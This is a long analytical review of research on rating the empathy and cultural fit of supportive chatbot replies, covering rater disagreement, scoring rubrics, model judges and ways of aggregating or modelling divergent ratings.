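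Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*, asked a single group of 36 Chinese American family caregivers to compare culturally adapted and unadapted replies. The caregivers had lived in the United States for an average of 21 years. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered messages about caregiving, in Chinese, with and without an extra sentence instructing them to consider the caregivers' Chinese background and to use language, values and a communication style that fitted it.

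| | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o, with | DeepSeek-V3, without | DeepSeek-V3, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural competence (1–7) | 4.01 | 5.00 | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| Cultural relevance (1–5) | 2.96 | 3.63 | 2.98 | 3.22 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.94 | 3.39 | 3.41 |
| Raters who liked this version best | 5 | 19 | 4 | 8 |

The sentence significantly raised all three of GPT-4o's scores but none of DeepSeek's. Xie and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have gained less because they developed the other instructions for GPT models. Developers can't assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another.

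GPT-4o's improvement is less clearly cultural. In one example, a caregiver faced a difficult decision about their mother. The unadapted reply called the decision hard and asked about the biggest challenge. The adapted reply praised the caregiver's "sense of duty and filial piety" and said that any decision would reflect their care for her. Caregivers of any background might like that reassurance. Xie and colleagues would have needed a second group of raters from another culture to find out how much of the improvement was specific to Chinese Americans.

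The researchers also chose messages that left plenty of room for cultural adaptation. They kept 45 of the 144 messages that community partners wrote, leaving out those that were too general, such as "I am too stressed". The sentence would probably help less with the messages they dropped, which may well resemble much of what people send to chatbots.

Xie and colleagues argue that the sentence made the replies seem more empathic by making them more culturally responsive. After they adjusted for the change in cultural relevance scores, the effect on empathy almost disappeared. But each rater scored the same replies for both empathy and cultural relevance, so someone who liked a reply for any reason might have scored it higher on both.

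Agreement between the raters looks high, with an ICC of 0.86, but Xie and colleagues don't say which form of ICC they used. If it describes the average of all 36 raters, the reliability of a single rater is only about 0.15 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Although the raters shared an ethnic background, a country and a caregiving role, their choices of best and worst version also suggest that preferences varied a lot from person to person. The adapted GPT-4o replies were the most popular, but 17 of the 36 raters preferred another version, and four liked the adapted replies least.

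### Replies in Ukrainian, Korean and Japanese

Sometimes a model's replies are just badly written in the user's language. *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) compared three models' replies in English and Ukrainian to messages about panic, loneliness, displacement and similar troubles. One native Ukrainian speaker with advanced English scored 300 of the replies from 1 to 5.

| | Empathy: English | Empathy: Ukrainian | Naturalness: English | Naturalness: Ukrainian |
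|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.14 | 3.56 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.44 | 2.72 | 3.56 | 2.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.70 | 2.58 | 3.92 | 2.16 |

Llama's Ukrainian replies were stiff and full of clichés and translated phrases, and the rater found them much less empathic than its English ones. This is a useful warning to developers, but because one person judged both languages, the comparison can't show whether Ukrainians and English speakers have different standards, or whether other Ukrainians would agree with the rater.

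Chorna also had three language models score the replies. Their scores were only weakly correlated with the human rater's for empathy (0.20) and naturalness (0.15), and not significantly correlated for cultural grounding (−0.10). The AI judges gave Gemini and Llama higher scores for cultural grounding in Ukrainian than in English, while the human rater scored both much lower in Ukrainian. The AI judges may have missed real faults, but the weak correlations could partly reflect one person's tastes.

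Researchers have tested whether language models can judge how much emotion a reply in Korean should express. Forty native speakers read 12 short scenes and, for each, chose the most fitting of four replies or wrote their own. Three of the replies were written by people and increased in length, and the fourth was written by an AI. The speakers tended to choose shorter replies between close friends and longer ones from a parent to a child. The researchers gave the same test to a range of language models, and most chose the AI-written reply more often than people did. The researchers concluded that most models over-empathise.

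However, the AI-written replies averaged about 43 words, compared with 14 for an ordinary human reply, so the models may have been favouring length rather than emotion. The experiment also had no raters from another country, and Canadians might be just as put off by 43 words of sympathy from an acquaintance who usually says about ten words on the phone.

Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *I Understand How You Feel*, came closer to comparing two groups. Three native speakers judged whether the reply to each of 100 English and 100 Japanese utterances should validate the person's feelings. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.448). Agreement was lower when native speakers rated the quality of validating replies on six dimensions (alpha = 0.394).

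Pang and colleagues didn't test whether English and Japanese speakers judged differently, but their accuracy figures allow a rough comparison. The English speakers appear to have wanted validation after about 63% of utterances, and the Japanese speakers after about 71%. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the two groups may have read different utterances. Still, these figures don't support the idea that Japanese speakers want others to acknowledge their feelings less often.

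### Disagreement among Arabic speakers

*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of disagreement within one language community. Six models each answered 1,623 Arabic questions on topics such as religion, family, gender and politics. Three native speakers, usually from different regions, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and explained their scores in writing. The raters came from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria and gave 29,214 ratings in all. The questions concern contested values, not distress, so the results are only indirect evidence about how people judge replies meant to comfort.

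The raters' ICC was 0.58 and their weighted kappa was 0.54. Two raters' scores for the same reply differed by one point on average. Altinisik and colleagues had asked raters to judge replies by widely recognised community norms rather than personal taste, which should have made agreement easier. They also picked topics where Arab and Western views contrast sharply, and chose not to try to capture differences among Arabs.

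The 50 replies with the most widely scattered scores had all received both a 1 and a 5, which is unsurprising because the most scattered sets of three scores on a five-point scale always include both. The raters' written explanations are better evidence. In almost every case, the raters at both extremes gave coherent reasons. They usually disagreed about whether a good reply should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or present different views even-handedly. Agreement was lowest on gender (alpha 0.458) and politics (0.470).

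A developer who asked these raters what Arabic speakers want would get at least two thoughtful but incompatible answers. People from the same culture could easily disagree about the woman crying at work, too. In a family where duty to parents matters a great deal, one sister might think the chatbot should remind the woman of that duty, while another might think she needs to talk to someone who, for once, doesn't bring it up.

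### Separating language, country and personal background

Researchers often use a person's language or country as a proxy for their culture, but these don't always match. For example, a woman born in Seoul may have lived in Toronto for twenty years and write to a chatbot in English. Her ideas about what is comforting could come partly from Korea, partly from Canada and largely from her own family.

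The language a person writes in affects the reply they receive. Altinisik and colleagues asked the models their questions in both Arabic and English, and scored the replies with an automatic system trained on the human ratings. Gemini 3.1 scored 3.92 in Arabic but 3.26 in English. People keep their values when they switch to English, but the reply they get may fit those values less well.

Havaldar and colleagues used only English conversations, so their Japanese raters may have applied norms they associate with speaking English. Some raters were also volunteers from the researchers' American university. If they had lived in the United States for long, the study may have understated the differences between countries.

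Country is an equally rough guide to culture. Liu and colleagues defined cultures by how Reddit posters described themselves rather than by nationality or language. Most posts in their Chinese set came from people in English-speaking countries, and the researchers chose raters to match. That was sensible, but it means neither their Chinese results nor those of Xie and colleagues describe what people in China want.

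Personal background and relationships may matter more than language or country. The Korean raters changed their preferences depending on who was comforting whom, and the Indian raters distinguished between office and home. Religion can also explain part of what looks like an ethnic difference, as it did among the American students who rated religious messages in a study by Samter and colleagues.

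### Differences between people in the same country

None of these studies separates the variance in ratings between countries from the variance between people within each country. The data from Havaldar and colleagues would allow only a rough estimate, because they include just three raters per country. A difference between country averages can hide a lot of variation within each country.

Suppose people in two countries rate the feeling-first reply. Ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both, and country A's mean is half a standard deviation higher than country B's. Pick one person at random from each. The difference between their ratings has a mean of 0.5 standard deviations and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that A's person gives the higher rating is therefore

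Φ(0.5 / 1.41) = Φ(0.354) ≈ 0.64

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In the other 36% of pairs, the person from the "lower" country likes the reply more.

If the two countries have the same number of raters, their means lie 0.25 standard deviations above and below the overall mean. The variance between countries is then 0.25² = 0.0625, compared with 1 within each country, so country accounts for 0.0625/1.0625, or about 6%, of the total variance.

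| Gap between the two means, in standard deviations | Chance that a person from the higher country rates higher | Share of variance between countries | Chance that panels of three show the countries in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 1% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 6% | 27% |
| 1.0 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

The last column matters for studies with two or three raters per culture. If two countries really differ by half a standard deviation, panels of three from each will show the opposite difference more than a quarter of the time. Researchers would need about 22 raters per country to reduce that risk to 5%. Having the same three people judge more conversations helps only partly, because their personal tastes will influence all their ratings.

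### The stereotyping objection

Developers could adapt replies to each user's culture, but this risks stereotyping people. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a 17-year-old from Sudan who can't have therapy because of the stigma and hopes that boxing will help him manage his anger. The adapted reply says that Arab cultures expect men to be stoic, and suggests talking to a trusted relative or friend. He hadn't mentioned stoicism, and he might well resent a chatbot explaining his own culture to him. A scoring system could reward the remark, because one of the paper's criteria for cultural awareness is that a reply reflects knowledge of the culture.

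The Arabic ratings strengthen the objection. When Altinisik and colleagues added a sentence telling models to answer in line with Arabic values, Gemini 3.1's score rose from 3.92 to 4.57, and GPT-5's from 3.62 to 4.15. But the automatic scorer had learned from averaged ratings, which hide the raters' disagreement about whether a reply should take an Arab-Islamic position at all. A model that always takes one will please some Arabic speakers and displease others.

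Defenders of adaptation can reply that an unadapted chatbot isn't culturally neutral. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that advises someone to cut ties with their family for their own happiness, without acknowledging the importance of family duty. Such advice also makes assumptions about what people value, which developers may not notice because they share those assumptions. This is a good reason to distrust the default replies, but it doesn't show that a person's nationality is a good guide to better ones.

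Suppose researchers measure how much more each person likes the feeling-first reply than the advice-first one, and the mean is 0.25 standard deviations above zero in country A and 0.25 below zero in country B. About 60% of people in A then prefer the feeling-first reply, and about 60% in B prefer the advice-first one. If both countries have the same population, sending everyone the same reply gives half of them the one they prefer. Sending each country the reply most people there prefer raises that to 60%. This is a worthwhile improvement for a chatbot with millions of users and no other information about them. But 40% of people would still get the reply they like less, and the chatbot would have chosen it based on their country.

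A chatbot usually has other information about the person, because the person has just written to it. In the CultureCare ratings, marked passages from the person's own post did better than role-play, which supports using that information. For the Sudanese teenager, the relevant passage was about stigma. The person who answered him on Reddit took it into account by asking whether he could find a discreet therapist, without mentioning Arab men.

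People rarely explain what everyone around them takes for granted, so general knowledge of their culture can help a chatbot interpret what their words leave out. If missing a parent's birthday dinner is a serious matter in the woman's family, that would help explain why her sister's accusation hurt so much. It wouldn't show whether she wants to ring her mother now, talk about her guilt or get through the meeting. Using culture to interpret what someone has written is therefore easier to defend than using it to decide what kind of comfort they want.

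### The missing study

Researchers still need to have large groups from several countries judge the same supportive AI replies to the same distressed messages. With 400 people in each of four countries, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two countries. Participants would choose the better reply from pairs of decent replies that differed in one respect, such as whether feelings or advice came first, or whether the reply focused on the hurt or on the future. A few weeks later, they would judge some of the pairs again so researchers could estimate how much of the disagreement was random error.

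Participants would also describe a problem of their own and choose between replies to it. Before seeing any replies, they would answer questions about their religion, family responsibilities and how they like others to comfort them. Bilingual participants would receive the replies in either English or their first language, chosen at random. Writers fluent in both languages would write both versions so that neither sounded like a translation.

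If country explained only a few per cent of the variation and people's stated preferences explained much more, developers would do better to ask users what they want than to guess from their location. If people in different countries still preferred different replies after the researchers accounted for those preferences, developers would have good reason to set different defaults and hire raters in each country. The bilingual participants might also choose differently depending on the language they read. In that case, someone who switched from Korean to English during a conversation might then want a different kind of comfort.

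## What low agreement means for scoring rubrics

Suppose a benchmark gives a chatbot 82 out of 100 for emotional appropriateness. The score mostly reflects the chatbot's replies if raters agree closely. With low agreement, it also depends on who was on the panel, and another panel might have given 74 or 88. Anyone who quotes the score needs to know how much it would change with different raters.

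### The highest score a model can reach

When people's ratings are the answer key, disagreement between raters limits how well any model can score. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a political-science comparison, people chose between two statements. Two judgements of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time, and no automatic scorer could have matched more than 87.1% of the judgements. If 85.5% of people preferred the same statement in every pair, two people picked at random would agree about 75% of the time (0.855² + 0.145²), while a scorer that always picked the popular statement would match 85.5% of judgements. A model that picks the majority's choice can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

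For numerical scores, the limit depends on the reliability of the raters' average:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the average)

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies this to ratings of how safe streets look in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, so the limit was 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

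If one clinician's scores have a reliability of 0.25, the average of three clinicians' scores has a reliability of 0.50, which limits a model's correlation with that average to about 0.71. A model that reaches 0.65 has little room to improve. A model trained on the same three clinicians' earlier scores could exceed 0.71 by learning their personal habits, but it would not necessarily predict other clinicians' scores any better.

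### When two chatbots can't be ranked

Suppose six raters score the same replies by chatbots X and Y.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's average minus Y's | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

X leads by 0.1 points. Differences in rater leniency can't explain the lead, because every rater scored both chatbots. But of the 20 possible panels of three raters, 11 put X ahead, seven put Y ahead and two have them tied. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −0.37 to 0.57. The effect of changing raters is larger than the lead, so the developer can't say which chatbot people in general would score higher.

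Adding replies would make each rater's figure more precise but wouldn't make the six raters more representative. The developer would need about 160 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead this small, and half of them might still prefer Y.

Researchers can easily miss this problem if they treat every rating as independent. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured its effect using datasets in which many people had rated the same items. They simulated one model that answered like the human raters and a worse one with 30% of its answers randomly changed, then tested whether a given number of ratings was enough to tell them apart.

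In one dataset, 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 simulated ratings, the p-value (the chance of so large a gap between equally good models) was 0.019 when the researchers ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they kept track. For social-media comments that the same people had rated in batches, keeping track of the raters raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues recommend that developers consider using more than the usual three to five raters per item.

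Systems are harder to rank when they are close in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of systems that write long answers to research questions, model judges agreed less with people when the comparison included only the best systems. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) found that rankings of five to seven text-to-speech systems became stable only with about 100 to 200 raters. Those raters were judging voices, so the number needed for supportive replies could be quite different.

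### Agreement in four published rubrics

Published agreement figures for sensitive conversations measure different things, even though they look similar. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for replies to people with psychosis. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tests VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots handle suicide risk. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports how much clinicians agreed about replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses physicians' judgements from a large medical benchmark.

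| Rubric | Raters | What they judged | Agreement | Chance-corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis criteria | Two people without clinical training | Seven yes-or-no behaviours | Kappa 0.80 | Yes |
| VERA-MH | Six clinicians, three per conversation | Five dimensions, each scored from specific behaviours | Alpha 0.77 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Expert clinicians | Overall verdict: desirable or undesirable | 71–77% | No |
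| HealthBench | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Single yes-or-no criteria, many of them value judgements | No split on 77.5% of cases | No |

OpenAI's 77% and VERA-MH's 0.77 are far from equivalent. If clinicians accept half of the replies, 74% agreement gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.48. If they accept 80%, the same agreement gives a kappa of only 0.19. In HealthBench, physicians judged that replies met the criterion 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance on about 65% of cases. They agreed on about 78%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.38.

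Raters did better with lists of behaviours than with overall verdicts, but the rubrics were also tested with different raters, training and replies. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, in which pairs of actors played the same patients in consultations with doctors and AI systems. Scores on narrow, behaviour-based items ranked the doctors and AI systems more consistently than several broad ratings did. One of these unreliable broad ratings measured how well the patient's concerns had been addressed, which is close to emotional appropriateness.

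The two high figures may also overstate the raters' reliability, because each pools several criteria. Suppose two raters answer at random, saying yes 90% of the time on one criterion and 10% of the time on another. They agree on 82% of replies for each criterion, as often as chance predicts, so both kappas are 0. Pooling the criteria makes yes and no equally common, which lowers chance agreement to 50%. The pooled kappa is (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.64, which Landis and Koch would call substantial. Researchers should therefore compute reliability for each criterion before combining them. In VERA-MH, clinicians disagreed 25% of the time overall but 34% of the time on whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care.

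Raters can also reach high agreement because a rubric fixes the answer to a disputed question. Two of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed about whether a reply must mention that it comes from an AI. Under VERA-MH, leaving this out counts as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Clinicians can apply that rule consistently even if they disagree about whether the omission matters.

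Scoring rubrics can conflict. Under the psychosis criteria, a chatbot should not challenge a delusion, give advice beyond a referral or encourage the user to keep talking. OpenAI published an improved reply to someone who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply tells the user that this can't happen, suggests calming exercises and invites them to continue the conversation. This reply would fail all three criteria, although clinicians helped develop both sets of standards. The kappa of 0.80 shows that two people could apply the psychosis criteria consistently, but not that those criteria describe the best response.

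### Automated judges

Benchmarks increasingly use language models as judges, and developers can use the judges' scores to train chatbots. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared four model judges with three experts who had psychiatric training. The judges and experts all scored replies to 1,000 messages on four "cognitive" and three "affective" attributes. The table gives the range across the four judges. Inflation is a judge's average score minus the experts' average.

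| Attribute | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Inflation (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance (cognitive) | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness (cognitive) | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance (cognitive) | 0.31–0.73 | 0.14–0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety (cognitive) | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy (affective) | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
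| Helpfulness (affective) | 0.73–0.90 | 0.39–0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding (affective) | 0.36–0.87 | 0.18–0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

Badawi and colleagues conclude that model judges are more reliable on cognitive attributes than on affective ones. That holds for guidance and informativeness, but the judges did worst on relevance and safety, which are also cognitive. The low reliability for safety may partly reflect restricted range, because the experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance.

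For empathy, the judges ranked the chatbots much as the experts did but scored them more leniently, and a developer could correct for that leniency. However, these ICCs compare each chatbot's average over 1,000 messages, so they don't show that a judge can tell which of two replies to the woman crying at work is more empathic.

Scores can depend more on which model does the rating than on what is being rated. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 models with various prompts and scoring methods to make 880 automated raters, which scored 189 people's depression from interviews. In the main analysis, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between the people explained only 10.5%.

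Two reasonably accurate raters, picked at random, disagreed about whether to flag a person for depression 40% of the time. Much of this disagreement arose because some raters were more lenient than others. When Lin used 40 people's questionnaire results to reset each rater's threshold, disagreement fell to 20%. The rest came mainly from raters ranking people differently, which a new threshold can't fix.

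These raters judged patients, not chatbot replies, and they had a questionnaire to calibrate against. Nothing similar exists for emotional appropriateness, so a developer would have to calibrate the judge to somebody's ratings. Whoever supplied those ratings would largely set the judge's standard.

A judge that perfectly predicts the average rating can still reproduce one group's standard. Suppose seven out of ten raters give a 5 to the reply that addresses feelings first and a 2 to the reply that gives advice first, and the other three do the reverse. The averages are 4.1 and 2.9. A judge that returns those scores matches the gold labels exactly, but it always ranks the two replies in the opposite order from three of the ten raters.

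Model judges can also miss errors that only some readers notice. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in stories, ideas and advice written by language models. One story used the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. No model judge found more than 48% of the errors that the native speakers had marked. This evidence is indirect because the texts weren't replies to people in distress, but a supportive reply can easily contain similar errors.

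A good overall figure can hide failures on the most important criterion, as it did with dismissive replies in the study by Kumar and colleagues. Reese and colleagues compared the majority vote of three model judges with the two human raters' agreed answers. The kappa was 0.74 overall but 0.34 for whether a reply embellished a delusion. In VERA-MH, four model judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus at alphas of 0.77 to 0.82, but they missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 ratings that the consensus had placed in the most harmful category.

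### A rubric for the woman crying at work

Suppose a developer's rubric has one item, "Rate the reply's empathy from 1 to 5". The developer could rebuild it as follows.

1. Replace the item with narrower questions, such as whether the reply mentions something she wrote, how many suggestions it makes, and whether telling her to apologise is intrusive.
2. Have at least 20 counsellors and 20 lay raters answer the questions about 60 replies, some of them deliberately bad, and answer again for some of the replies a few weeks later.
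3. Compute agreement separately for each question, both within and between the two groups, before calculating any total or testing a model judge.
4. Find out why agreement is low where it is, and fix what can be fixed.
5. Sort the remaining questions by how the benchmark will use them.

Step 3 should come early, as a project that labels research questions in astronomy shows. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), the kappa between people was only 0.17, so their labels were not a dependable reference for testing a judge. The paper recommends measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge against their labels.

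In step 4, the developer should check for too little variety in the replies, unclear wording and missing information about the woman. HealthBench suggests that missing information matters, because physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. The developer could therefore write two versions of the woman's message, one adding "I just need to get through this meeting" and the other adding "I need to talk to someone". This wouldn't remove all the disagreement, since these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split.

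After step 5, the rubric might look like this.

| Use | Criteria for this message | What the benchmark reports |
|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour | Refers to something specific that she wrote | Pass or fail |
| Forbidden behaviours | Mocks or denies her feelings; presents a guess about her sister's motives as fact | Pass or fail |
| Accepted range | At most one question about her feelings; at most three suggestions; takes less than a minute to read | Inside or outside the range |
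| Reported by rater group | Whether the reply acknowledges her distress enough; whether raising guilt helps; whether telling her to apologise is caring or intrusive | Share of each group that finds the reply acceptable |

To set the ranges, the developer should ask raters which amounts they would accept, not only which they like best. A reply with one question scores no higher than a reply with none, so the benchmark wouldn't push every chatbot towards the same style.

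All three replies to the woman pass the firm checks and fall within the ranges. "It's only a dinner, so stop crying" and "She did it to humiliate you" would both fail. The invented results below show what the group reports could add.

| | Acceptable to counsellors | Acceptable to lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling-first reply | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Advice-first reply | 6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Brief practical reply | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

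The counsellors rank the feeling-first reply highest, and the lay raters rank it lowest. If the developer pools the groups, the feeling-first and brief replies tie at 27 acceptances out of 40, so which reply ranks highest overall depends on how many raters the developer hires from each group. The differences among the lay raters are too small to interpret, since 12 acceptances out of 20 has a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. But a single average would hide the counsellors' doubts about the advice-first reply, which are worth reporting.

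### Whether this weakens safety standards

Critics could object that the rebuilt rubric gives developers an excuse to drop inconvenient rules. Psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD. If requirements were treated as matters of opinion wherever agreement was low, standards could become loosest where a bad reply does the most harm. A developer could also advertise only the results from whichever group liked its chatbot best.

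Rater agreement shouldn't decide which rules are firm. A rule can be a minimum requirement because breaking it could seriously hurt someone, even if raters find it hard to apply. If the woman had written that she wanted to die, the rubric should require the chatbot to ask directly about her safety and give her a crisis contact. Warmth shouldn't make up for leaving these out.

In VERA-MH, the most serious fault in a dimension determines its rating. The clinicians gave the most harmful rating 53% of the time for failing to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The drawback is that a disagreement about one behaviour can move a rating from one extreme to the other. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

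Low agreement on a firm rule is a reason to rewrite the rule, train the raters and add examples. Until agreement improves, the developer can have a clinician review any reply that even one rater flags. Publishing the rules and rater groups before testing, and reporting every group's results, would make it harder for the developer to pick the raters who gave the best scores afterwards.

Firm rules still require someone to choose between clinical opinions, as the conflict over challenging delusions shows. Developers should say who made that choice and what harm each rule is meant to prevent. A rule against giving out suicide methods would easily meet that test, but a rule that every reply must explore the user's feelings before offering help probably wouldn't. The woman with a meeting in an hour, for example, might prefer to get help right away.

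## Whether to model disagreement or average it

Firm rules can block the worst replies to the woman crying at work, but the feeling-first, advice-first and brief practical replies all pass. A developer has to train the chatbot to choose among these three, using scores from raters who disagree. The usual approach is to average the scores. The alternative is to model the disagreement by training a system to predict how widely raters' scores will spread, or how a particular person or group will score a reply.

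### The case for averaging

Averaging cancels out much of the random error in individual scores. It is also simple, because nearly every training method accepts one number per reply and the developer doesn't have to record who gave which score.

A single standard also makes it easier to hold a developer to account. The developer can publish the standard, and outside testers can check whether the chatbot meets it. If the chatbot applied a different standard to each user, testers would struggle to tell a bad reply from one that suited that user's unusual taste.

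Raters may also agree enough about empathy for an average to be meaningful. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that users tend to agree on which replies to a question are more empathetic, and it uses the median rating as the label. Some of the replies it compared were similar in length and content and differed only subtly in empathy. But this agreement is about how much empathy a reply contains, and raters who agree on that can still disagree about whether a warmer reply is appropriate, for example when the user has a meeting in an hour.

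Averaging is harder to defend when raters disagree about values. Jafari and colleagues call it a policy choice, because the average determines which mistakes a chatbot makes and who bears the risk. A cautious standard that ends supportive conversations early may do the most harm to people who can't afford a therapist, while a lenient one may do the most harm to someone in acute crisis who needs a referral.

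Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each factor and averaging ratings only where it is adequate. This is sensible, but it would have ruled out averaging for all eight of their own factors, because none reached their minimum reliability of 0.40 for a single rater.

### Estimating which raters make mistakes

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more careful way of combining labels. Their method needs a record of which label each rater gave. It first estimates the correct labels, for example by majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, uses those error rates to improve the estimated labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The output is a probability for each possible label and a table of error rates for each rater.

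Suppose 30% of replies are truly intrusive. Rater A flags 90% of the intrusive replies, while B and C each flag only 40%. All three wrongly flag 10% of the acceptable ones. If A flags a reply and the others don't, the two possibilities compare as follows:

intrusive: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.097

acceptable: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.057

The probability that the reply is intrusive is therefore 0.097 / 0.154, or 63%, even though two of the three raters passed it. A majority vote would have passed it too, so this method works better when one rater notices what the others miss.

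The method still assumes that each reply has one true label. It estimates raters' error rates from how they agree with one another, so it tends to treat a consistent minority as inaccurate. If seven raters in ten think that unsolicited advice is intrusive and three think it is caring, the model will probably estimate that the three often miss intrusiveness. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects to treating raters "purely as noisy sensors of an objective truth" and proposes treating their labels more like votes.

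### Predicting the spread, the person or the group

Other methods drop the assumption of one true label.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | All the scores for each reply | The share of raters expected to give each score |
| One prediction per rater | Scores, and who gave them | Each rater's expected score |
| Jury learning | Scores, who gave them, raters' characteristics, and a jury the developer chooses | That jury's expected verdict |
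| Distributional preference learning | Choices between pairs of replies | A range of values for each reply |
| Framework-declared annotation | Scores, and the priorities each rater stated beforehand | A separate set of scores for each framework |

A soft label keeps the whole spread of scores. If five raters give the advice-first reply 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, its soft label is 40% fives, 20% threes and 40% ones. Training brings the model's predictions closer to these shares. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) explains that researchers who keep only the most popular label lose the minority's answers, the winning margin and any sign of a tie. It also cautions that five votes don't reveal exactly what a whole population thinks. If 30% of people would find a reply intrusive, a random panel of five will include none of them about 17% of the time.

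Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, predict each rater's label separately, using one shared language model with a small output layer for each rater. They point out that majority votes can give two very similar replies opposite labels because different people happened to rate them, even if each person was consistent. On seven subjective tasks, their method did as well as the baseline models or better. Its uncertainty estimates also tracked real disagreement more closely than the usual measures did.

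*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a developer decide whose predicted scores count. The developer might give six jury seats to counsellors and six to people who have used chatbots for support. The system fills the seats by sampling matching raters from the dataset, predicts each juror's score for a new reply and takes the mean. It repeats this many times with different jurors and reports the median of the means. The developer's allocation of seats can determine which reply wins, just as the mix of raters could with the rebuilt rubric, but jury learning makes that choice visible.

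Jafari and colleagues propose framework-declared annotation, in which experts would state their clinical framework before scoring and researchers would keep the scores separate by framework. The proposal is untested, and a broad label for a clinician's theoretical approach may not be enough to predict how that clinician will score a reply. Asking for specific rules, such as whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI, would have separated two of the three psychiatrists in the study. If experts declare such rules, researchers should check whether the rules predict scores on new replies.

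### Hidden groups in preference learning

Many developers don't collect scores at all, but train the reward model on people's choices between two replies. The standard method gives each reply one value, u, and assumes that

probability of choosing a over b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when raters' choices between replies depend on something the model can't see, such as who is choosing. It proves that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the model ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that a reply wins against the alternatives.

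The Borda count can give surprising results. Suppose users fall into two groups that the reward model can't tell apart.

| | 60% of users | 40% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | Feeling-first | Brief practical |
| Next | Brief practical | Advice-first |
| Least liked | Advice-first | Feeling-first |

The brief reply beats the advice-first reply every time and the feeling-first reply 40% of the time, averaging 70%. The feeling-first reply beats each of the others 60% of the time. The advice-first reply averages 20%. The reward model therefore scores the brief reply highest, even though 60% of users prefer the feeling-first one. If the developer had left out the advice-first reply, the feeling-first reply would have scored highest.

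Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the larger group pretended to prefer the advice-first reply to the brief one, the brief reply's average would fall to 40%, and the feeling-first reply would win with 60%. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who know their feedback shapes the chatbot might.

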